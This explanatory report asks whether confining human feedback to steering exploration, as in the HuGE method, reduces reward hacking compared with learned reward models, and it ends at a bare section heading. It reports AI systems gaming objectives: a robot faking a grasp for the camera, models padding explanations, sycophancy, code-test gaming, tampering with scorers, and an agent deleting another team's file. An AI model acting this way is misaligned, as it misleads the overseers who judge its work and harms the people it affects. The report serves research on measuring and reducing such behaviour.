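# Does restricting human input to steering data collection reduce reward hacking in agents?

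## What are the two ways people can influence what an agent learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that scores its behaviour. An agent may control a robot, play a game or, if it is a language model, write text. Classical methods take the reward as given. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, winning or losing is a natural reward in games, and engineers can sometimes build a robot's reward from measurable quantities such as energy use or collisions. Much of what people want is harder to measure, so developers now often learn the reward from human judgements.

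A reward of either kind is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want, sometimes badly. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training objective while doing worse at what people wanted. People can define what the agent maximises, or they can influence only which experiences it gathers, while another rule decides what it learns from them. The second approach has been proposed as a remedy for reward hacking, but it is still unclear whether it leaves an agent less to exploit when human feedback is wrong.

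### A robot learning to open a cabinet

Suppose designers want a robot arm to open a hinged kitchen cabinet door but have no program for doing so. They show people pairs of images from a fixed camera and ask which is closer to an open door. Most people answer sensibly, but some prefer images in which the arm hides the door, because from that angle a gripper lying across the front looks much like one working the handle.

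The example combines two real experiments. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) asked 109 non-experts in 13 countries to compare images of a simulated kitchen where a robot had to open a slider, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The misleading view comes from a different experiment, described in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). An agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, and the human evaluators mistook this for a grasp.

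The state is the robot's situation at one moment: the angles of its joints, the position of the gripper, the angle of the door. An action is one command to the motors. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each situation, in practice usually a neural network. After each action the agent receives a reward $r$, and the return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

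$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The average return of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$, written $J_R(\pi)$, is the number that training pushes up.

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. A robot that has never touched the handle has no data on what happens when it pulls. The policy that gathers the data, called the behaviour policy, may differ from the policy the agent is learning, though often it is the same policy with random noise added. "Off-policy" algorithms can learn from data gathered by a different policy, so people can steer how the agent gathers data without changing how it learns from that data.

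### The two jobs of a reward

A reward defines which outcome counts as good. It also influences where the agent explores, since an agent tends to return to where it has received reward before. Torne and colleagues observe that these two roles are independent and that designers can separate them.

A reward of 1 for an open door and 0 for everything else defines success well but does little to guide the agent towards it. An arm that moves at random may never open a door, so every attempt scores zero. Engineers often respond with reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress, such as approaching the handle and then touching it. Designing these rewards takes skill. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a robot that learned to stack one brick on another only with a cost function of five terms, all of which needed careful weighting.

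Shaping can also change which policy is best. In a boat-racing game that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, the designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, intending to guide it around the course. The best policy under this reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race. "Potential-based" shaping is safe because each bonus equals the change in some fixed function of the state, so the bonuses around any loop cancel out. Other kinds of bonus may change the best policy.

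Human feedback mixes the two kinds of influence in the same way. An annotator who prefers a gripper on the handle to a gripper near the floor gives the agent a useful hint about where to explore. If that preference is used as the reward, it also helps define success.

### From pairwise choices to scores

Whichever job the comparisons do, something has to turn a pile of "left" and "right" answers into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 and closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. If $f(A)$ is the score of image $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

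$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{f(A)}}{e^{f(A)} + e^{f(B)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network $f$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the formula to clips one or two seconds long, where a clip's score is the sum of the rewards the network predicts for its moments. Torne and colleagues applied it to single states, where the question is which state is closer to a given goal.

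The formula has no term for whether the annotator was right. Suppose 70% of annotators wrongly prefer a hidden door to a door standing slightly ajar. The best fit then puts the hidden door ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This accounts for slips, but not for a misreading that many people share. In this example, it would widen the lead to about 0.96, because the model would attribute some of the minority's correct answers to chance.

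### Objective-setting and data-steering designs

In an objective-setting design, human input becomes the reward or loss that the agent optimises. The standard example is the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and learns to get higher predicted reward, people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learns from their answers to predict the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took them between half an hour and five hours per task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version for language models, adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

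In a data-steering design, human input changes only which experiences the agent gathers or keeps, and never their score.

Many older methods fall along this line. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sorts them by the stage at which advice enters: the reward, the value estimate, the policy or the single decision. In its formulas, $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat H(s,a)$ is a model's prediction of how much a human trainer would approve of that action. A weight $\beta$, which shrinks as training goes on, sets how much the approval counts.

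| Method | What human input changes | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | The whole reward | Objective-setting |
| Reward shaping | The reward: $R' = R + \beta \hat H$ | Objective-setting |
| Value shaping | The value estimate: $Q' = Q + \beta \hat H$ | Objective-setting |
| Advice on actions | The action taken: the one with the highest $Q + \beta \hat H$, while $Q$ itself stays as it was | Data-steering during training |
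| Choice of exploration targets | The place from which the agent explores | Data-steering |
| Screening | Which samples remain in the training data | Data-steering |
| Penalty | The reward of flagged samples | Objective-setting |

Advice on actions can do more than steer data collection. While the robot trains, a suggestion to pull the handle only produces data about pulling, and the robot learns from what follows. If the adviser stays in place after training, it chooses the robot's actions directly. The learning algorithm also matters. Q-learning updates its value estimates as if the agent will next take the action it estimates to be best, whereas a related algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so the advice influences SARSA's estimates through that action.

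Other methods can either set the objective or steer data collection, depending on how they use the human input. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, review a scheme in which a supervisor blocks catastrophic actions, and they treat a block as strong negative feedback. A block sets the objective if the agent receives it as a low reward, but steers data collection if it only stops the action and adds no score. The same survey covers systems in which a trainer names the correct high-level goal and the agent learns to imitate that choice. The trainer's label is the training target, so it sets the objective for choosing goals, even though the trainer never scores individual motor commands.

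Filtering is the hardest method to classify. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes several repairs for language models that have learned to exploit a reward. One subtracts the suspect part of the reward, which is a penalty. Another draws several responses to a prompt and uses the corrected reward to filter out those that depend on the exploit. Dropping a flagged response is steering in the sense that it leaves the scores of the others unchanged. But if the filter keeps only the top-scoring responses and the policy is then trained to imitate them, the policy moves towards whatever the filter selects for.

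### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) < J_{\tilde R}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi').$$

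A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Suppose policy $\pi$ pulls a cabinet door halfway open in plain view, while policy $\pi'$ leaves the door closed and holds the gripper in front of it. If the score fitted to people's comparisons is higher for $\pi'$, the score is hackable.

Omitting something from a reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth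 more to the owner.

Such lucky cases depend on the set of possible policies being small. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies just as the true reward does. Almost any usable proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, but that does not mean training will find a way to exploit it. They suggest that learned rewards may serve better as aids to policy learning than as specifications to optimise, though they add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. Their suggestion is close to the idea behind data steering.

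Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find that standard too strict and tie the term to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This rules out absurd cases such as maximising the exact negative of what people want. Hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the agent worse off, in true return, than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) condenses the threshold into one line:

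$$J_R(\pi^*_{\tilde R}) < J_R(\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi^*_{\tilde R}$ is the policy that does best on the proxy. Suppose a robot that copies a few demonstrations opens the cabinet in 30% of attempts. If the best policy under the image score opens it in 5%, that is hacking. If it reaches 35% when 90% was possible, the result is mediocre, and Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking. The definition of Skalse and colleagues suits the question of whether an objective can be exploited at all; the base-policy test suits the question of whether a particular agent has done so.

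The vocabulary for reward hacking is loose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward gaming, reward overoptimisation and specification gaming among the synonyms and near-synonyms. They group camera-angle tricks by robots with the rewriting of software tests by coding agents, because both interfere with the channel through which people observe the work. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), hacking can arise even when the reward model fits the preference data well, because optimisation then selects for high predicted rewards while the true target remains unknown.

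Two other failures look similar to hacking because the arm also fails to open the door. An agent is stuck in a local optimum when every small change to its policy lowers the return, even though some larger change would raise it a lot. For example, the arm might push at the door's edge and move it a centimetre, while any slight variation moves it less. An agent that learns too slowly has not had enough informative experience. Telling these failures from hacking requires plotting proxy and true return together. In hacking the two diverge, often after rising together at first. In a local optimum both level off below the best achievable return, and in slow learning both rise slowly or stay flat.

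Poor optimisation and reward hacking also need different fixes. A stronger optimiser may get an agent out of a local optimum, and more data helps a slow learner, but neither corrects a wrong objective. Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flawed algorithm, and they warn that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one misses. The distinction matters for the robotics evidence because Torne and colleagues attribute the poor results of policies that maximise a learned reward largely to noisy scores with several local peaks. A policy stuck on the wrong peak has failed, but not necessarily by hacking the reward.

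### Goals and hindsight

An agent that never maximises a human score needs another objective, which in the robotics work is reaching goals. A goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes a target state $g$ as an extra input and is trained to reach it. The reward is 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. Real systems relax this test by requiring only that the object come within a fixed distance of its target, or that part of the state, such as a door's angle, match the goal.

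This reward is sparse, and as *GCHR* (2025) notes, an agent that does not reach the goal gets no learning signal. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which the state is a string of bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a random target string. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, but beyond about 40 bits it would in practice never reach the target.

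Hindsight relabelling avoids this problem by treating a state the agent reached as the goal, which turns a failed attempt into a correct example. For example, a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net would have scored if the net had been further right. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved strings of up to 50 bits.

In an example three-step attempt at the cabinet, the goal is a fully open door. The robot starts at rest with the door shut ($s_0$) and reaches out ($a_0$), which puts its gripper on the handle ($s_1$). It pulls ($a_1$), and the door comes ajar ($s_2$). Then it swings its arm sideways ($a_2$), which leaves the door ajar and the arm across the camera's view ($s_3$). The reward is zero throughout. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) pairs every action with every later state, which gives six examples here.

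| State | Action | Relabelled goal | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, at rest | $a_0$, reach | $s_1$, gripper on handle | 1 |
| $s_0$, at rest | $a_0$, reach | $s_2$, door ajar | 2 |
| $s_0$, at rest | $a_0$, reach | $s_3$, arm across view | 3 |
| $s_1$, gripper on handle | $a_1$, pull | $s_2$, door ajar | 1 |
| $s_1$, gripper on handle | $a_1$, pull | $s_3$, arm across view | 2 |
| $s_2$, door ajar | $a_2$, swing | $s_3$, arm across view | 1 |

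The policy then learns by imitation. Training raises the probability of the recorded action, given the state, the relabelled goal and the steps left. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead recompute the reward for the new goal and train on the result with an ordinary off-policy algorithm. Either way, each example correctly shows a way to reach its goal, though not necessarily the shortest. Three of the six accurately show how to end up blocking the camera. None of them has a blocked camera labelled as an open door, regardless of how the annotators judged the image.

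However, relabelling does not take the robot to new states. If no attempt gets past "ajar", no example shows how to reach "open". Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the method of Torne and colleagues, therefore uses people's comparisons to train a goal selector, which picks the visited state that the robot should return to and explore from. Annotators who favour the hidden door will send the robot back to $s_3$ more often than is useful, but the six rows of the table will still be true.

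## Why do agents exploit objectives that people define?

Hindsight examples stay true even when annotators misjudge images. The same misjudgements can mislead an agent that maximises a score learned from those annotators, because the score defines success. How much harm a wrong score does depends on how hard the training process searches for high-scoring behaviour.

### The preference-training loop

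Training on human preferences starts with behaviour from the current policy. For a language model, people read two responses to the same prompt $x$ and pick one, which yields a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Developers then fit a reward model $R_\theta$ by minimising

$$-\sum \log \frac{e^{R_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{R_\theta(x,y_w)} + e^{R_\theta(x,y_l)}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to every recorded choice. The comparisons pin down scores only for responses like those that people saw. For anything else the network extrapolates.

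Policy optimisation comes next. As Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, write it, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. All this can go on for many rounds without anyone reading the responses.

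Finally, people compare samples from the new policy, and developers refit the reward model. They need new comparisons because optimisation moves the policy towards behaviour that the first batch didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Pong using a reward model fitted only to early comparisons. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Beigi and colleagues describe the typical language-model pipeline as fitting the reward model first and then optimising against it. Developers decide whether to ask annotators for more comparisons after that.

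### How random errors become systematic

Suppose a robot has 100 possible behaviours of equal true value, and a reward model scores each with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Training favours the behaviour with the highest score, which on average is about 2.5 above the true value. This overestimate would be about 1.5 with 10 behaviours and about 3.9 with 10,000, so a wider search increases it even though the scores are no less accurate.

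Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) traces reward hacking to the same cause.

The curse affects the policy only if the errors persist. If a new random error occurred each time the robot repeated a behaviour, the errors would average out over many attempts. But once developers have fitted a reward model to a finite set of annotators' answers, it gives the same behaviour the same wrong score every time, even if the annotators' original mistakes were random. Policy optimisation can then favour behaviours that the model scores too highly.

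Real behaviours also differ in true value, which softens the conclusion. If true values and errors are normally distributed with variances $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the expected true lead of the top scorer is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ times its apparent lead. With equal variances, half of the apparent lead is real on average. Selecting the top scorer then gains less than the scores suggest, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. Selection lowers true value only if the errors are worst among the highest scores.

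Khalaf and colleagues build a small example of that kind. Proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true value rises with the proxy score up to about 0.92 and then drops, reaching zero at a proxy score of 1. The selection method is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Their formula for the expected true value gives these results:

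| Responses drawn | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

They also prove that, for best-of-$n$ and a family of similar methods, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation grows stronger. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", which is too strong, because the theorem also allows the true reward to rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If the true reward does peak, it peaks only once, so developers who can measure it on a sample of responses can find the peak and stop optimising there.

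### Can any proxy be safe?

A designer might hope to find a proxy on which no such fall is possible. Skalse and colleagues proved how rarely one exists. Their argument starts from the fact that expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a),$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits usually counting for less.

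Suppose a robot can leave a cabinet door shut, open it halfway or open it fully, with true values of 0, 1 and 2. A proxy scores the same outcomes 0, 1.5 and 2. If the robot must always choose the same outcome, the proxy is unhackable because it ranks the three correctly. If the robot can randomise, the proxy becomes hackable. A policy that opens the door fully 70% of the time and leaves it shut otherwise earns 1.4 on average on both measures. Switching to a policy that always opens the door halfway raises the proxy return to 1.5 but lowers the true return to 1.

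The theorem extends this to the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random. Unless one of the two rewards is constant, only a proxy that ranks these policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable. This result depends on the policy set. Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for deterministic policies, or for any finite set of policies. Language models sample their words from probabilities, so the stochastic case describes them better, although no network can represent every possible policy.

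In the cabinet example, however, the best policy under the proxy still opens the door fully. Experiments are needed to find out whether training changes the policy in a harmful way.

### From the robot hand to measured curves

In the 2017 preference work of Christiano and colleagues, a simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object. The evaluators could not judge depth from a single camera, so the developers drew thick lines in the scene to make depth easier to see. Hiring more evaluators would not have helped, because they all would have had the same misleading view.

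An anecdote like this doesn't show how the true reward changes during training, and measuring that takes far more judgements than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparison data raised the gold score that a policy could reach.

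Khalaf and colleagues used a similar design to study mistaken labels. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, an existing model trained on human preferences. They trained small proxy models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They either left the labels intact or corrupted 25% of them at random, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They then applied best-of-$n$ selection to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. Hacking sometimes appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent when the proxy had less data.

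They present these effects as curves and don't summarize them with a single number. The finding about data is less reassuring than it sounds, because Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy with little data may bring a deceptive early gain before the decline, whereas with a large dataset the errors may appear immediately, so that the true reward falls from the start. Users are no better off in such a run, even though it has no early peak. In a few runs, the true reward fell or stagnated at first and improved only with many samples.

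A separate test introduced errors into the proxy only among the top-scoring responses to one prompt. Even when the errors affected just the top 5% of 60,000 responses, a milder selection rule beat best-of-$n$ by about 10% once $n$ reached roughly 50. A proxy that is accurate for almost all responses can therefore still lead to bad selections, because an optimiser selects mainly from the top-scoring ones.

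### Which errors do the damage?

Gold reward models are also learned, so an apparent hack may partly reflect their faults. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true reward can be calculated exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and a language model has to explain the decision by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could work out which features determined each decision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers and also scored every response with an exact verifier.

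One flawed verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough features to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. By the end of training, the flawed score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

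When one verifier sometimes made random errors in counting the features the model had cited, learning weakened but, unlike with other errors, no padding appeared. This can be reconciled with the finding on label noise, because Khalaf and colleagues put their errors into the labels, and a reward model then fixed them in place before optimisation began. Random miscounts spread over all ten features don't reward any particular trick, unlike the verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues call optimistic, which overrate a behaviour that the policy can easily produce.

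In all ten runs replicating the padding result, the model ended with a lower true score after training with the lenient verifier than after exact training. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. The size of the loss varied between setups, and five planned attempts to explain the variation were inconclusive.

### A rising reward can hide a growing share of hacks

Developers watching a training run usually see the proxy reward and little else. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what that leaves out. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are in fact wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, the share of correct responses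 is

$$p(1-q).$$

Training increases the share of responses that the verifier accepts, whether or not those responses are correct. Suppose the verifier at first accepts 60% of responses and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all responses are correct. Later it accepts 90%, and 80% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by half, but the share of correct responses has fallen from 30% to 18%.

Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that make $q$ grow. First, wrong but accepted responses contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they are, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. Second, all responses depend on the same network parameters, so an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour the accepted errors even more, though it can also hold them back. In simple one-step decision problems, both reward and correctness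 improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had deliberately made the task exploitable and had included copied hints in the model's earlier training, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

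They also prove that developers cannot detect the problem from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, response, verdict and parameter. The record would be the same if all the accepted responses had been correct. Telling the two cases apart requires information about correctness from a source other than the verifier.

### How often current agents cheat

Tests of deployed models suggest that cheating is still common in some and rare in others. The reward-hacking benchmark in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,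 2026) gives more results from the same test: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Cheating here includes an agent tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent was asked to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models mean little, because each scenario ran only five times.

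All five frontier models in a series of British government cybersecurity tests took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, had not prompted any model to cheat. It used a language model to search the records for cheating and treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds, since the language model may miss cases.

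Whether agents exploit an objective also depends on their instructions and on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

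These tests record how trained models behave but not which objective caused the behavior, so they cannot show how much of the cheating comes from human-defined rewards. However, cheating rates vary widely between models, which makes it hard to argue that training on such rewards must produce agents that cheat often.

### How far better feedback reduces hacking

Defenders of preference training take that last point further and argue that hacking comes from poor feedback and unchecked optimisation, both of which developers can improve. Beigi and colleagues compared several remedies on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B cover two exploits. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

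| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Reward model, no safeguard | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| With a penalty on drift | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| With an ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| With a reward model retrained on known exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| With an auditor that lowers suspect rewards | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

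The penalty on drift, which is the KL term from the training loop, reversed about 40% of the rise in sycophancy and a quarter of the rise in code gaming, but it lowered helpfulness by nine points. An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models. This cancels errors unique to one model but not errors the models share because they learned from similar data. The ensemble reduced both exploits slightly more than the KL penalty did, but it also lowered helpfulness more.

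Retraining the reward model comes closest to the fresh comparisons in the original loop. Beigi and colleagues first trained a separate model to find exploits, then fitted the reward model to its output. This undid about three quarters of the rise in sycophancy and nearly half of the rise in code gaming. Their own method adds an auditor, a classifier that estimates whether a response is genuine and reduces the response's reward if not. This reduction is a penalty, so the design is still objective-setting as this report uses the term. It removed nearly all the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, but code gaming still ended at almost five times its rate before reinforcement learning. These figures come from the method's developers.

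Drift limits have a further weakness. Khalaf and colleagues can set the strength of selection to stop where the true reward peaks, but finding that peak requires a sample of responses with true scores. Moya and colleagues prove that limits based only on the policy and the verifier cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses.

Extra information about correctness helped much more. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers and used the results to correct each training update. Responses to test prompts were correct 97.2% of the time when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% of the time when they audited only a quarter. The audits supplied the right answer each time, which is easy when the task is replacing digits. The people who watched the robot hand would have failed as auditors too, because a false grasp looked the same as a real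 one from their camera angle.

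## How does an agent learn when people only steer its exploration?

Annotators who cannot see past a robot's arm will give wrong answers under any training method. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), those answers influence where the robot practises, and a separate rule decides what it learns there. Torne and colleagues combined two existing techniques, returning to a known state before trying anything new and training a policy on the robot's own relabelled attempts. They added a goal selector that learns from people's comparisons.

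### One round of HuGE

Suppose the cabinet robot is partway through training. It has touched the handle and pulled the door ajar once, but it has never opened the door fully. The next round goes as follows.

| Step | What happens | Do people's comparisons affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a goal | The program draws a goal from those the designers chose, here an open door | No, though people supply the goals |
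| 2. Pick a state | The goal selector picks a state the robot has already visited, such as "door ajar" | Yes |
| 3. Return | Starting from rest, the robot uses its current policy to reach that state | Only through the choice in step 2 |
| 4. Explore | The robot takes random actions for a set number of steps | No |
| 5. Store | The program saves the whole attempt | No |
| 6. Relabel | The program treats the states that the robot reached as goals | No |
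| 7. Train the policy | The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, given the state, the reached state and the steps left | No |
| 8. Ask people | Annotators say which of two visited states is closer to the goal | Yes |
| 9. Train the goal selector | The program fits the goal selector to all the answers so far | Yes |

Torne and colleagues call the state picked in step 2 a breadcrumb. While the robot explores, its policy's target is the breadcrumb, so the robot may be trying to get back to "door ajar" rather than to an open door. At this stage, only the goal selector uses the open door, to estimate distances to it. After training, the designers give the policy the open door as its target and no longer need the goal selector.

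The robot switches from returning to exploring when it reaches the breadcrumb, runs out of time or gets stuck. A robot that stood still for 50 steps would add 50 examples of standing still to its training data, and the policy might learn to stop there, so the program also drops redundant states before saving an attempt. Detecting a stuck robot is easy when the state is a list of coordinates. For camera images, Torne and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether two images show states only a few steps apart.

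The best length for the random phase depends on the task. In one experiment, a real robot arm learned to draw the letter U on an erasable board, where every wrong stroke stayed visible and spoiled the rest of the attempt. The researchers therefore allowed only a few random steps at a time and expanded the exploration slowly.

In the experiments with human annotators, the program asked for 20 comparisons after every 50 attempts. Annotators could answer that they did not know, and training continued if nobody responded within 30 seconds. The goal selector can keep working between answers because it is a neural network that can score states nobody has compared.

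Designers can also start with demonstrations, as Torne and colleagues did on real robots, where learning from scratch would have been too slow. The policy first imitates a handful of human-guided attempts. These attempts also provide the goal selector's first comparisons, on the assumption that later states in a demonstration are closer to the goal than earlier ones. Because the policy trains directly on human behaviour, people are doing more than steering its exploration.

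### How comparisons become destinations

Let $d(s,g)$ be the goal selector's estimate of the distance from a visited state $s$ to the goal $g$. Torne and colleagues give $d$ opposite signs in their formulas for training and using the goal selector, but here a smaller $d$ always means closer. The goal selector learns these estimates by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to people's comparisons, with $-d$ as the score. Only the differences between the estimates affect the fit, so they are not distances in centimetres.

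The goal selector could always pick the state with the smallest estimate, but then one bad estimate might send the robot to the same useless place every time. It draws at random instead, with probabilities that favour the closer states:

$$P(s \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha\, d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha\, d(s',g)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the visited states. The number $\alpha$ expresses how far the designers trust the estimates. At zero, the robot returns to every visited state equally often. With three visited states, the shares are:

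| Visited state | Estimated distance | Share at $\alpha = 1$ | Share at $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door ajar | 0.2 | 46% | 81% |
| Gripper on handle | 0.5 | 34% | 18% |
| Arm at rest | 1.0 | 21% | 1.5% |

If mistaken answers swapped the estimates for the ajar door and the resting arm, the robot would return to the ajar door, the most useful state, in about 21% of rounds instead of 46% at $\alpha = 1$, and in about 1.5% instead of 81% at $\alpha = 5$. This share never reaches zero, because $e^{-\alpha d}$ is positive for any finite distance.

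At $\alpha = 1$, the odds that the robot returns to one state rather than another equal the odds in the annotators' votes, provided the goal selector fits those votes exactly. If 70% of annotators wrongly prefer a hidden door to one that is ajar, the robot returns to the hidden door seven times for every three times it returns to the ajar one. At $\alpha = 5$ the ratio becomes $(7/3)^5$, or about 69 to 1, so when the robot chooses between the two, the annotators' common mistake sends it to the wrong door almost every time.

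A low $\alpha$ also makes robots visit many uninteresting states. If one state is at distance 0.2 and 100 others are at distance 1.0, the first receives about 2% of the visits at $\alpha = 1$ and 35% at $\alpha = 5$. Designers have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing how good the feedback will be.

### Learning from wherever the robot ends up

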